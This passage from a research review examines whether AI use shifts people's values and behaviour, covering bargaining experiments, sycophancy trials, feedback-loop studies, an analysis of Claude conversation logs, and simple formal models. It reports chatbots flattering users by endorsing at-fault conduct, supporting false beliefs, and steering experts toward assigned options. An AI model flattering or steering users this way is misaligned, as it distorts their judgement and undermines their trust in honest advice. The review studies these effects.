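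The most relevant result comes from the 2024 experiments, in which researchers invited participants to play again and told them that their answers would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still rejected more unfair offers, although their original reason for doing so was gone. The 2023 paper had announced a follow-up session "within the next few weeks". If the 2024 experiments followed a similar schedule, the change lasted much longer than the value shift in Rahman and colleagues' study.

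This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing that people carry behaviour over from an encounter with AI. Treiman and colleagues call the new behaviour a habit, and Ho told *Communications of the ACM*, in the article *Role Reversals*, that the changes "persisted over time". "Habit" may be too strong a word, because the first session took about six minutes, which allows little repetition compared with months of checking the phone at breakfast. Participants may instead have remembered which offers they had turned down and applied the same standard again.

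They might also have come to value fairness more, or concluded from their own play that they are people who don't put up with unfair treatment. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations because they measured only behaviour, and in the same game both times. It would help to know whether the former trainers also began to divide money more fairly themselves, or to rate equality as more important in a general questionnaire.

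It is also unclear why people changed their play. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), Kool points out that the researchers didn't ask participants about their motives. The training instructions may have brought out an existing tendency to reject unfair offers. If so, the experiment is closer to one in which researchers bring a value to mind and observe its effect on behaviour.

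Three later experiments, reported in *Do people think fast or slow when training AI*, support this simpler explanation. Some participants trained an AI that would later respond to proposals from them or from others. Someone who wanted to make money should have accepted every offer, since the AI would then learn to accept low offers too. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, which looks more like an immediate dislike of unfairness than a plan.

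Dealing with an AI can also have the opposite effect. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* describes experiments in which people first met an unfair algorithm in a game where one side alone decides how to divide the money. In a later task, they were less willing to punish a person who behaved unfairly. The experiments had no fair or neutral algorithm for comparison, so they can't show whether the unfairness caused this or whether any dealings with a machine would have done the same. Training an AI made people less tolerant of unfair offers, while being treated unfairly by an AI made them more passive, so the person's role may matter more than the presence of AI.

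### Justifying what the person has done

Chatbots often approve of what their users have done. AI researchers call such excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault. In 51% of these cases, the models told the poster that they were not at fault.

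The researchers then ran two preregistered experiments. In one, 804 people read a description of a conflict and imagined themselves as the person at fault. In the other, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that was either flattering or not. Everyone then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

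| Flattering compared with non-flattering AI | Imagined conflict | Participant's own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right the person felt | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |

The effects on people's own conflicts were smaller but clear. They may overstate the effect of flattery alone, because the comparison chatbot didn't endorse people's actions and could have widened the gap by making them doubt themselves. The study measured a judgement and an intention immediately after the conversation, but did not check who apologised.

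Warning people about a chatbot's flattery doesn't seem to reduce its influence much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment that recruited 2,800 people. Those who remembered a dispute discussed it with a flattering chatbot. They saw either no label, a notice that the chatbot was not human, or a warning about flattery, with or without a statement of the harm it can do. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how right they felt they were in the dispute or how willing they were to make amends.

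Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering chatbot less often mentioned the other person in the conflict or their point of view, which may explain the effect. Something similar might explain the rise in personal focus in Rahman and colleagues' study, if those conversations also centred on the interests of the person facing the dilemma. Neither study set out to test this, and in both cases people could recover their concern for others as soon as something reminded them of it.

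A lower willingness to apologise does not show that someone has come to value other people less. The employee whose assistant tells her she did nothing wrong on Tuesday may conclude that forwarding the question was helpful after all, which is the easy way to reduce her dissonance. Her behaviour could then drift a long way while her answers to a values questionnaire stayed the same.

Repeated justification might eventually change the value too, through self-perception, because she would not remember feeling bad about not helping. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again, which makes repetition more likely, although each of them had only one conversation.

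### Learning from the record

An AI that learns from people's choices can exaggerate a slight tendency in those choices and pass it on. Glickman and Sharot (2024) demonstrated this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, which reports experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first experiment, 50 people saw each group of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

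The researchers trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on these answers. It then classified 65% of new groups as more sad. The increase came from inconsistency in the answers. When the researchers trained the network on correct labels and switched 3% of them to "sad", its bias stayed at 3 percentage points. When they used random labels, 53% of which were "sad", it classified every group as sad. If the labels are unrelated to the faces, a network is right most often when it always chooses the more common label.

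Another group of people then worked with the biased network. Working alone first, they judged 49.9% of the sets of faces to be more sad. In each of the next 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer to the same faces, and could then change their own. Glickman and Sharot focused mainly on the first answer in each trial, which people gave before seeing the network's. On average, 56.3% of these answers were "more sad", rising from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last.

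People who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased. Those who saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person became more biased, though less than people who knew the answers came from an AI. So the network influenced people both because its answers were more biased and because people knew they came from an AI. Accurate AI improved people's judgements in these experiments.

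This was a change in judgement over one session, with the AI still present. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports an experiment that tested what happens once the AI has gone. It randomly assigned 199 people to do a classification task with or without a biased AI, then had them continue unaided, including on new material. The paper concludes that people take on the AI's bias.

There are good reasons not to treat a shift in how people judge faces as a small version of a shift in values. The faces have a correct classification, so it is sensible for someone who thinks the AI is better at finding it to adjust her answers. A program isn't obviously more accurate about how much she should care about her colleagues. People also have no stake in whether a group of strangers looks sad.

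Other AI systems may do what the network did with the data. Suppose the employee forwards 53% of her colleagues' questions, and each choice depends on things the assistant has no information about, such as how tired she is. The assistant's predictions will be right most often if it always predicts "forward". If it then forwards questions by default, her slight tendency becomes a rule, and she has to make an effort to help in person. Models in which an AI learns from the person it influences deal with this case formally.

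Glickman and Sharot's network learned from one group and influenced another, but they didn't feed the second group's answers back into its training. The experiment therefore shows two halves of a feedback loop, but not whether the bias would keep growing, level off or die out over many rounds with the same person.

Predictions may also influence people directly. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), participants could take both a guaranteed reward and a box, or only the box. In games of this kind, the box contains something valuable only if a system predicted that the player would take only the box. Participants were more likely to give up the guaranteed reward when they thought an AI had made the prediction than when they faced a random system.

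In a version with five rounds, the AI made the same prediction about a person every time. Among the 100 people it predicted would leave the guaranteed reward, the share who did so stayed about the same. Among the 101 it predicted would take both, the share who took both rose over the rounds, which made the AI look increasingly accurate. These players may have taken the guaranteed reward because they kept finding the second box empty, rather than because they adopted the AI's picture of them. The study measured behaviour over a few rounds, and it shows how a prediction can help to make itself true without changing anything the person cares about.

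### Trials that followed people for weeks

Repeated use might have effects that don't show up in a single conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 people, including one that followed participants for three weeks. In that study, the researchers randomly assigned participants to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot talked to it every other day and answered surveys after each session, every week and at the end.

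This design improves on the experiments on single conflicts by including a group without AI and letting effects build up. The paper concludes that flattering AI made dealing with other people feel harder and less satisfying over time. Someone who finds her friends hard work compared with a chatbot may see them less, and might then come to care less about friendship, as the explanation based on rewarding experience would predict.

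But the trial measured people's attitudes towards their own relationships, and people can find relationships exhausting and still value them highly. Detecting a change in benevolence would also have required questions about people in general, and a survey some time after the conversations had stopped.

Other trials tracked behaviour. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who used a companion chatbot, designed for friendly conversation, with people who played word games. Four weeks after the study ended, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Only 14 in the chatbot group had kept using the chatbot after the study, and six still used it. In the other group, 40 had kept playing word games, and 26 still played.

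Assigning people to use a chatbot for a while therefore does not reliably create a lasting habit. If value drift needs months of repetition, many people may stop using the chatbot before it can happen. Employees whose firm has built the assistant into their email have less opportunity to stop, so habits at work may last longer than this trial suggests.

Behaviour can also change without any visible change in motivation. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), people used a chatbot that coached them to be more physically active. Their reported step counts rose by about 67 steps for each day since they had enrolled, but their intention to follow the advice and their confidence that they could do so showed no significant change. This analysis did not compare them with people who had no chatbot, so the season or enthusiasm for counting steps might explain the rise. The result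 is still a reason not to infer a change in motivation from a change in behaviour alone.

In *Bloom* (2025), people with an exercise chatbot said their view of physical activity had changed, but so did people in the control group, which shows why a comparison group matters for attitudes as well. The chatbot users described the benefits of exercise in more specific terms. One participant reported feeling more motivated but otherwise no different about exercise, a distinction that a single question about attitudes would probably miss.

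Long trials exist, but researchers have mostly designed them to answer other questions. For example, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of an app at several institutions, measured emotional and social well-being over time. Adding a values questionnaire before the trial and some weeks after it would have taken each participant a few extra minutes.

### The link nobody has tested

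The experiments measured different outcomes, and the ones with the longest follow-up did not measure values.

| Experiment | What it measured | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Value priorities | One task after the conversation, about six minutes |
| Treiman and colleagues | Behaviour in a bargaining game | A later session of the same game |
| Cheng and colleagues | Judgement of one's own conduct, intention to make amends | Straight after the conversation |
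| Glickman and Sharot | Judgement of faces | During the session, with the AI present |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | Attitudes to relationships | The end of three weeks |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | Continued use of the chatbot | Four weeks after the study |

None of these experiments tested whether users' lasting values change as a result of actions that an AI changed or carried out. Rahman and colleagues measured values, but they varied a conversation rather than a routine. Treiman and colleagues changed what people did and found that the change persisted, but didn't ask what participants valued. A complete test of the loop would also need the AI to learn from the same person's changed behaviour, which none of the experiments attempted.

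Researchers already have the tools to test the missing link. The three short questionnaires that Rahman and colleagues made each correlated closely with the full one (0.88 to 0.97 for the four groups of values), so researchers could measure the same people's values before, during and after a trial without repeating a question. They could add these questionnaires to the randomised workplace trial described earlier. They would need many more than 50 people in each group, because a lasting change in values is likely to be smaller than the brief one Rahman and colleagues found.

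Experiments should also vary *who* acts. One group could answer colleagues with the assistant's help, while another lets it answer alone. If self-perception drives value drift, people who still write the replies should continue to see themselves as helpful, while those who let the assistant reply should gradually stop. If talking to the assistant matters more than acting, the two groups should change by similar amounts, provided they talk to it equally often. Records of how people use deployed AI systems can show how common each arrangement is, but they can't replace random assignment.

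## Records of how people use deployed AI systems

Participants in experiments usually have little at stake. They advise strangers, judge faces or bargain over a few cents. Records of real conversations cover decisions that matter to people, such as whether to leave a partner, and they cover far more people than any experiment could. But the records contain only what people typed, so researchers have to infer the rest.

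### Looking for distorted judgement in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1,499,397 conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They looked for three ways in which a conversation might lead users away from the facts or from their own values:

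- *Reality distortion*: Claude supports a false belief, for example that the neighbours are spying on the user.
- *Value judgement distortion*: the user lets Claude decide what is right or wrong, or who is a bad person.
- *Action distortion*: the user hands over decisions or actions that involve personal values, such as writing a message to end a relationship.

Following Schwartz, they define values as lasting principles that apply across situations. A transcript seldom reveals these, so they mostly measured the *potential* for distortion, which a conversation can have even if no distortion happens. They compare this to a doctor who controls a patient's prescriptions and so has potential influence even if she never misuses it.

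To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model first discarded those that looked like ordinary use of a tool, such as fixing code, which left 110,233 conversations. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each type of distortion in these as none, mild, moderate or severe.

For value judgements, a user in a mild case might ask once whether it was wrong to stop replying to a date, and Claude might say it was. In a moderate case, the user might ask repeatedly over eight messages whether they behaved selfishly about a sister's wedding. In a severe case, the user might ask more than 40 times whether they are a good person, or say that they trust Claude's moral judgement above their own. If Claude only agreed with a judgement the user had already made, the conversation did not count.

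The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports the severe rates for all three types. The combined rates for moderate and severe cases are the number of such conversations that Sharma and colleagues sorted into themes, divided by the sample size, so they may be slightly too low.

| Potential for | Severe | Moderate or severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 210 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 190 |
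| Action distortion | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 110 |

Between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations had milder forms. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of all use.

The severe rates are uncertain because they are so low. Sharma and colleagues checked Opus against human ratings of 50 conversations. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Severe value judgement cases made up only about 0.65% of the conversations that Opus rated, so wrongly rating one harmless conversation in 150 as severe would account for all of them. A check on 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate that low. In a test on 5,000 other conversations, the first model also wrongly discarded about 12% of those with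 moderate or severe potential.

The study would probably have missed the employee in the accounts department. Her colleagues' questions about train tickets and invoices are how-to questions, which the first model had instructions to discard. Sharma and colleagues also state that a change in behaviour isn't disempowering in itself. That is reasonable given what they wanted to measure, but it means that their rates cover cases where an AI's judgement might replace the user's and leave out cases where a harmless new routine gradually changes what the user cares about.

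### When a changed judgement counts as distorted

Where the potential was moderate or severe, Opus also looked for signs that distortion had happened. For value judgements to count as distorted, the transcript had to show that the user had adopted a moral view from Claude and had later regretted or rejected it *because* of Claude's influence. One example in the instructions is "You made me think X was okay, but it's not who I am". If the evidence was unclear, Opus was to answer "unknown".

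The instructions exclude several kinds of change:

- *Genuine moral learning*: the user thinks about Claude's view and comes to feel that the new position is their own.
- *Clarification*: Claude helps the user put into words a value they already held.
- *Regret about an action alone*: the user wishes they hadn't sent a message because it caused a row, but doesn't reject the value behind it.

They also exclude trying out a view without adopting it, changing a judgement after learning that it rested on a factual mistake, and doubts that come from somewhere else, such as a conversation with a therapist.

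Opus found no case of actual value judgement distortion in the December sample. This is very weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a case counted only if the user adopted a value, noticed that it wasn't theirs, blamed Claude and said so, all in the same conversation. Sharma and colleagues compare this to losing yourself in a relationship and realising it only years later. They also couldn't find a real example to test this part of the method on, so it is unclear whether Opus would have recognised one.

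Requiring regret creates a deeper problem, because someone whose values have drifted will judge the change by her new values and may well approve of it. She would then look like someone who had learned something. The same difficulty arises for philosophical tests of acceptable change.

### Evidence that users acted on the AI's view

A conversation counted as action distortion only if the user said that they had done something specific because of Claude and that it did not reflect their own judgement or values. A statement of intent, such as "I'm going to send it", did not count. Opus found action distortion in about 270 conversations, or 0.018% (95% confidence interval 0.016% to 0.021%). Typically, the user had sent a partner, former partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and then came back to say that it didn't sound like them.

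A conversation counted as reality distortion if the user said that they had acted on a false belief that Claude had supported, for example by quitting a job, or that Claude had convinced them of it. The user did not have to express regret. About 720 conversations (0.048%) met this test, and most of these users still held the belief.

These figures leave out everyone who followed Claude's advice and was content with the result. Such people may be common, because where the potential for action distortion was moderate or severe, Claude most often wrote a complete script, which the user appeared to adopt unchanged. For example, the figures would not include a woman who sends her sister a cold message that Claude wrote and feels fine about it. But if self-perception theory is right, her values are the most likely to change, because she may conclude that she never cared much about her sister's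 feelings. The study found thousands of occasions on which this might have happened, but cannot show whether it did.

Asking users to rate their conversations wouldn't reveal the problem either, because conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average, though those in which users regretted an action received one less often.

These ratings could affect later versions of an assistant, because developers often use people's preferences in training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that predicts which responses people will prefer, on 360 prompts written to elicit distorting replies. Choosing the responses it scored highest did not much change how often such replies appeared, so the model did not reproduce the full bias in users' ratings but did little to correct it.

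### The rise during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. The potential for all three types of distortion rose, mostly after May 2025, though moderate and severe cases together stayed below 10%. Actual reality distortion rose to about 1% in August and then partly fell. These rates are not comparable with those for December, because people may be more likely to rate a conversation that went very well or very badly.

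The increase began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it continued gradually for months, so the releases can't fully explain it. A shift towards personal topics can't explain it either, because the rates also rose within the topics where distortion was most common.

The people giving ratings may have changed. As Claude got better at coding, fewer users may have reported bad code, leaving a larger share of ratings from people with personal problems. The share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 76% to 84% over the period, which fits this explanation. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. Repeated use may have made people more deferential, as the two-way claim might suggest, but the researchers could not test this because they did not follow individual users.

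### Which values Claude expresses

The values an assistant expresses in its replies are one input to the loop between values and behaviour. In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues catalogued the values in Claude's replies. They started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answers depended more on interpretation than on facts. A language model then listed the values that Claude and its users had expressed.

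They define values much more broadly than Schwartz does. Any consideration about what is good or desirable counts if it guides a response, so "clarity" is a value. The most common of the 3,307 values they found in Claude's replies were helpfulness (in 23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Among users, the most common were authenticity (3.8%) and efficiency (2.6%). The users' figures are lower partly because the researchers counted only values that users stated outright, and users stated none in 54.9% of the conversations.

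Claude mostly supported the values that users expressed. It typically reframed them when people asked for advice about relationships or their own well-being, acknowledging their concern but suggesting another way to look at it. It strongly resisted users' values in 3.0% of conversations, usually when a request was likely to break Anthropic's rules.

Claude also tended to express the same values as the user, for example by responding to authenticity with authenticity. If that has any effect on users, it may strengthen values they already hold rather than give them new ones. But some of this similarity comes from the method, because the researchers told the model that identified Claude's values to look partly at places where Claude endorsed the user's values.

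Huang and colleagues did not measure how the replies affected people, and the values expressed in a reply may not predict its effects well. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, chatbots instructed not to argue for any value still shifted people's priorities.

### How an AI and its users could entrench each other's views

If an assistant repeats people's views back to them, and its developers train the next version on what people write, those views might grow stronger with each version. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) predicts that this will eventually lead to "lock-in", where one set of beliefs or values dominates and the alternatives fade away.

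Their formal model has N members: one AI and N − 1 people. They all estimate the same unknown number, and each takes a new, imperfect measurement of it every round. The people also receive the AI's current estimate, and the AI receives everyone's. Each member gives more weight to confident estimates and adjusts that weight by how much it trusts the source. λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person, and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI. A value of 0 means ignoring the other's estimate, and 1 means trusting it as much as one's own.

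The problem is double counting. Suppose the employee tells her assistant that most expense claims arrive late. Later the assistant tells her the same thing, and she takes it as independent confirmation, although it came from her. She is now more confident, so she gives the assistant a firmer report, and the cycle repeats. In the model, confidence changes as follows:

- AI's new confidence = its own evidence + λ₁ × the sum of all the people's confidence
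- each person's new confidence = own evidence + λ₂ × the AI's confidence

The AI's confidence passes to N − 1 people, who each multiply it by λ₂, and then returns to the AI, which multiplies it by λ₁. A full cycle therefore multiplies the AI's old confidence by (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If this product is below 1, old opinions fade, new measurements come to outweigh them, and everyone reaches the true value with probability 1. If it is above 1, confidence in old opinions grows exponentially. Evidence from measurements accumulates only at a steady rate, so it can never correct the early errors, and the probability of reaching the true value is 0. With 100 people, trust just above 0.1 in each direction puts the product above 1, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. When Qiu and colleagues ran the model, the group approached the true value with a product of 0.9, but all 15 runs with a product of 1.1 settled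 on a false value.

The threshold is harder to reach for one person with a personal assistant, because N − 1 is then 1 and λ₁ × λ₂ must be above 1. At least one of the two must therefore trust the other more than itself. The threshold may also be harder to reach in very large groups than the formula suggests, because, as Qiu and colleagues accept, people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The result also depends on nobody correcting for the double counting. If the employee knew that the assistant had learned about late claims from her, she could ignore its confirmation.

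The model is harder to apply to values, because the employee can check how many claims arrive late but has no comparable way to measure how much helping colleagues should matter to her. The people in the model also only measure and exchange estimates. The model shows how shared confidence could grow without good evidence, but it doesn't include any effect of behaviour on values.

### Simulated people who consult an authority

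Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They used a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, to play 100 people with views on a disputed topic. The same model played an authority that read everyone's views and announced a summary. The simulated people then updated their opinions according to how much they had been told to trust the authority. The four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds.

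Another language model rated each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. One topic was whether people will remember the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure for not retiring sooner. Opinions on it began in two opposing camps, with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9.

This shows that the loop can remove disagreement among simulated people, but it is weak evidence about real people. One model played all 100 people and the authority, so they may have converged on an opinion that the model already favoured. The simulated people also received no new evidence and had no friends or experiences that might have led them to disagree.

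### Whether users' ideas became less diverse

To test the hypothesis on real conversations, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of chats between 167,062 people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models over about a year. They used a language model to extract 5.4 million concepts from the chats, then arranged them in a tree with related concepts on the same branch. For the main analysis, they kept the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

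Their main measure of diversity asks how far apart two concepts from users' messages typically are in the tree. For each pair, they found the smallest branch that contained both:

- diversity = 1 − log(average of T ÷ B) ÷ log(T)

T is the number of concepts in the whole tree, and B is the number in the smallest branch that contains both concepts in a pair. If two concepts have nothing in common, only the whole tree contains them both, so B equals T. The score is 1 if no pair has anything in common and 0 if all the concepts are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, the score would be 0.5 if every pair's smallest shared branch held a thousand.

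On the main measure, diversity fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. Both trends were statistically significant.

The researchers then tested whether the *trend* in diversity bent downwards on three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. They reasoned that most other influences change gradually and wouldn't cause a sharp bend on those dates. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards all three times. But for one version, GPT-3.5-turbo-0125, only two of the six measures showed a clear downward bend, and one suggested an upward bend.

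A separate analysis covered the most active 1% of users and compared each person's messages before and after the switches, allowing for time, language and other factors. Diversity fell on all six measures, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. The p-value for the main measure was 0.07.

These results are suggestive at best. There were only three switches, and something else may have changed on the same dates. A newer version might also narrow what people write about without a feedback loop, for example by giving duller answers to political questions. The test can't show that the new version learned from people whom earlier versions had influenced, which the hypothesis requires. Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as early-stage and say that they aren't certain why diversity fell.

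The diversity of people's messages is also a poor measure of their values. Someone may stop asking about euthanasia because she has made up her mind, or because her father has died. And a group's values can drift without becoming less diverse if everyone's values move the same way.

### Recommendation systems

Systems that recommend videos or posts were learning from people's choices long before chatbots became common. Someone who watches a few chess videos is shown more of them, and watching some of those leads the system to recommend even more. This may make people keener on chess, or it may just give them what they already liked.

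The evidence on whether echo chambers entrench or polarise people's opinions is mixed. Qiu and colleagues cite several randomised trials in which they did, including one by Piccardi and colleagues (2024). They also cite contrary findings, including a study by Brown and colleagues (2022) of what YouTube recommends to real users. They cite a 2024 study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues on both sides. Two systematic reviews, from 2017 and 2021, did not settle the question.

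One reason for the disagreement may be that someone's feed can narrow without the person changing. A system can show someone little except chess without changing how much he likes chess, and he may have caused the narrowing himself by ignoring everything else. Trials that alter what people see can separate these possibilities better than viewing records can. Even in a trial, though, someone who becomes more hostile to another political party has changed an attitude, but not necessarily a value.

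The comparison with chatbots is also imperfect because recommendation systems adapt to each user, which may make people less alike, whereas developers have mostly trained chatbots on the combined preferences of many users, which may make people more alike. Qiu and colleagues expect personalised chatbots to replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. An assistant that learned only from the employee would be more like a recommendation system in this respect.

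### What chat records leave out

A year of the employee's records might contain thousands of forwarded questions but nothing about the evenings she spent training a new colleague. If helping still matters to her as much as ever, those evenings would show it. Sharma and colleagues could see even less, because they examined each conversation separately and could not link it to what the same person wrote a week later.

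Usage records begin too late to capture any change in values that led a person to start using the assistant. Comparing a user's first month with her twelfth wouldn't solve this, because she may bring different problems to the assistant as she gets used to it. If she begins asking how to get promoted, she may have become more ambitious, or she may always have been ambitious and only now trust the assistant with the question.

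Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) examined about 2,000 Claude users and found that their well-being tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. This is a correlation, and well-being isn't a value. But if value drift followed the same pattern, the number of messages the employee sent would be a poor guide to how far her values had moved.

Above all, records can't show what people would have done without the AI. When someone agrees with an assistant, the assistant may have persuaded them, or they may have thought the same anyway. Random assignment can distinguish these two cases. In a trial described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), an AI agent was randomly assigned an option to favour, and professional analysts chose that option 86% of the time. A record of the same sessions would have shown only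 that the analysts and the agent usually agreed.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could run such trials on real use with a browser extension that randomly alters a chatbot's replies. Combined with values questionnaires before and well after the trial, the extension could provide the counts of actions that most panel studies lack. But participants would have to consent, and people who know that researchers are reading their chats may behave differently, just as people rejected more unfair offers when they knew that an AI was learning from them.

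## A simple model of one person's values and habits

Experiments and usage records each capture only part of the loop between values and behaviour. A small model can put the parts together and show how far someone's values would move if the effects had a given size. The two cross-lagged equations from panel studies are enough for this, with one addition:

- next value = a × value + b × behaviour
- next behaviour = c × behaviour + d × value + outside push

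For the employee in the accounts department, the value is how much helping colleagues matters to her, and the behaviour is how many of their questions she answers herself. Both are measured in standard deviations from her usual level, and each step of the model covers three months.

- a is the share of a change in her value that remains three months later. If a colleague's illness makes helping matter more to her in March, some of that will have worn off by June.
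- b is how much answering more questions than usual this quarter adds to her value next quarter.
- c is the persistence of her routine. Colleagues who got an answer from her in spring tend to come back in summer.
- d is how much caring more about helping this quarter adds to her answering next quarter.
- The outside push is anything else that changes what she does. A group of trainees with a lot of questions is a positive push, and an AI assistant that answers for her is a negative one.

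In the calculations below, a is 0.57 and c is 0.40, the average stabilities over three months that Vecchione and colleagues estimated for Italian pupils. The value of 0.10 for both b and d is only illustrative. The pupils' averages were higher, at 0.13 for b and 0.18 for d, but stable differences between the children may have inflated them. None of the four numbers comes from adults who use AI.

### A single push and a lasting one

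Suppose trainees join the department for one quarter and push the employee's behaviour up by 1. The table compares this with a push of 1 every quarter, as if new trainees kept arriving.

| Quarter | Value, single push | Behaviour, single push | Value, lasting push | Behaviour, lasting push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 1.57 |
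| 4 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 1.69 |
| Eventually | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.73 |

After the single push, her value rises by 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 in the second quarter. In the third quarter, it is 0.57 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.097 above its starting level. After that, the increase fades because her behaviour is already almost back to normal.

Under the lasting push, her value and behaviour level off when each quarter's gain equals what fades. The value then equals 0.10 × behaviour ÷ 0.43, and behaviour equals (1 + 0.10 × value) ÷ 0.60. Together these give about 0.40 for the value and 1.73 for behaviour. If b were zero, behaviour would settle at 1 ÷ 0.60 = 1.67, so nearly all of its growth comes from the persistence of her routine and very little from the change in her value.

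If an assistant pushes her behaviour down by 1 every quarter, the numbers are the same but negative, and helping would eventually matter 0.40 standard deviations less to her. Among the Italian pupils, that would be about a third of a point on the six-point scale for self-transcendence.

In this model, lasting pressure matters much more than a single event because effects fade. This is also why 1,500 forwarded questions could each have a small effect without adding up to a complete change of character.

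It also affects how long a trial should last. After three months with the assistant, the value has moved by only a quarter of the eventual amount. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations, a trial needs about 1,600 people in each group, compared with about 100 for a difference of 0.40.

If the firm withdraws the assistant once her value has settled, the value starts to recover within two quarters, and after another nine months it is only 0.09 below its usual level. But the model assumes this recovery. Any a below 1 eventually brings the value back to zero, so the model can't produce drift that remains permanently after its cause is removed.

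### When the loop runs away

Values and behaviour can strengthen each other without spiralling. Whether they spiral depends on how much of a change in one remains after it has passed to the other and back.

A lasting rise of 1 in behaviour eventually raises the value by b ÷ (1 − a) = 0.23. A lasting rise of 1 in the value eventually raises behaviour by d ÷ (1 − c) = 0.17. One trip around the loop therefore returns 0.23 × 0.17, or about 4% of the original change. The next trip returns about 4% of that, so behaviour settles about 4% higher than it would without the loop.

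With a and c between 0 and 1, and b and d both positive, the loop runs away only if a trip returns more than it started with:

- b × d > (1 − a) × (1 − c) = 0.43 × 0.60 = 0.258

In the example, b × d is only 0.01. If b and d were equal, each would have to be above 0.51. Even the largest estimates for matching values and behaviour in the pupil study, 0.23 and 0.36, have a product of 0.08. Weak loops like these amplify a push slightly and then stop.

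The limit would be much lower if values were more stable. If 95% of a change in the employee's value lasted from one quarter to the next, the limit would be 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03, and effects of 0.18 in each direction would exceed it. Even with b and d at 0.10, a lasting push of 1 would eventually move her value by 5 standard deviations.

People work under steady pressure for years without changing much. If adults' values really are that stable, b is probably well below 0.10 for most of them. A noisy questionnaire can also make a loop look safer than it is, because it lowers the estimate of a and so raises the apparent limit.

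### Negative effects and thresholds

The behaviour-to-value effect could also be negative. An employee who has to answer far more questions than she would like may get sick of helping. With b at −0.10, a lasting push of 1 lowers her value by 0.37, and her behaviour settles at 1.60. In that case, an assistant that spares her the tedious questions would make her care more about helping.

Her behaviour settles at 1.60 if b is negative and 1.73 if b is positive, so it would look nearly the same in either case. Someone with a log of the questions she answers could therefore see exactly how her routine changed and still have little idea whether her value rose or fell.

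A threshold could make the effect of a temporary push permanent. Suppose that once her answering has fallen by 1.5, colleagues get out of the habit of asking her, which alone pushes her behaviour down by 1 every quarter. One quarter with the assistant lowers her answering by only 1, so she recovers. Three quarters lower it by 1.57, which crosses the threshold. Even if the firm then cancels the assistant, her colleagues still don't ask her, and her value keeps falling until it is 0.40 below its usual level.

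### When the people around her change

The employee's colleagues also influence what is normal in the office. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, describes a model in which people adopt a trait partly because it pays and partly because it is common. The trait might be answering colleagues in person. It spreads when this sum is above zero:

- α × σ × (p − k) + (1 − α) × (payoff with the trait − payoff without it)

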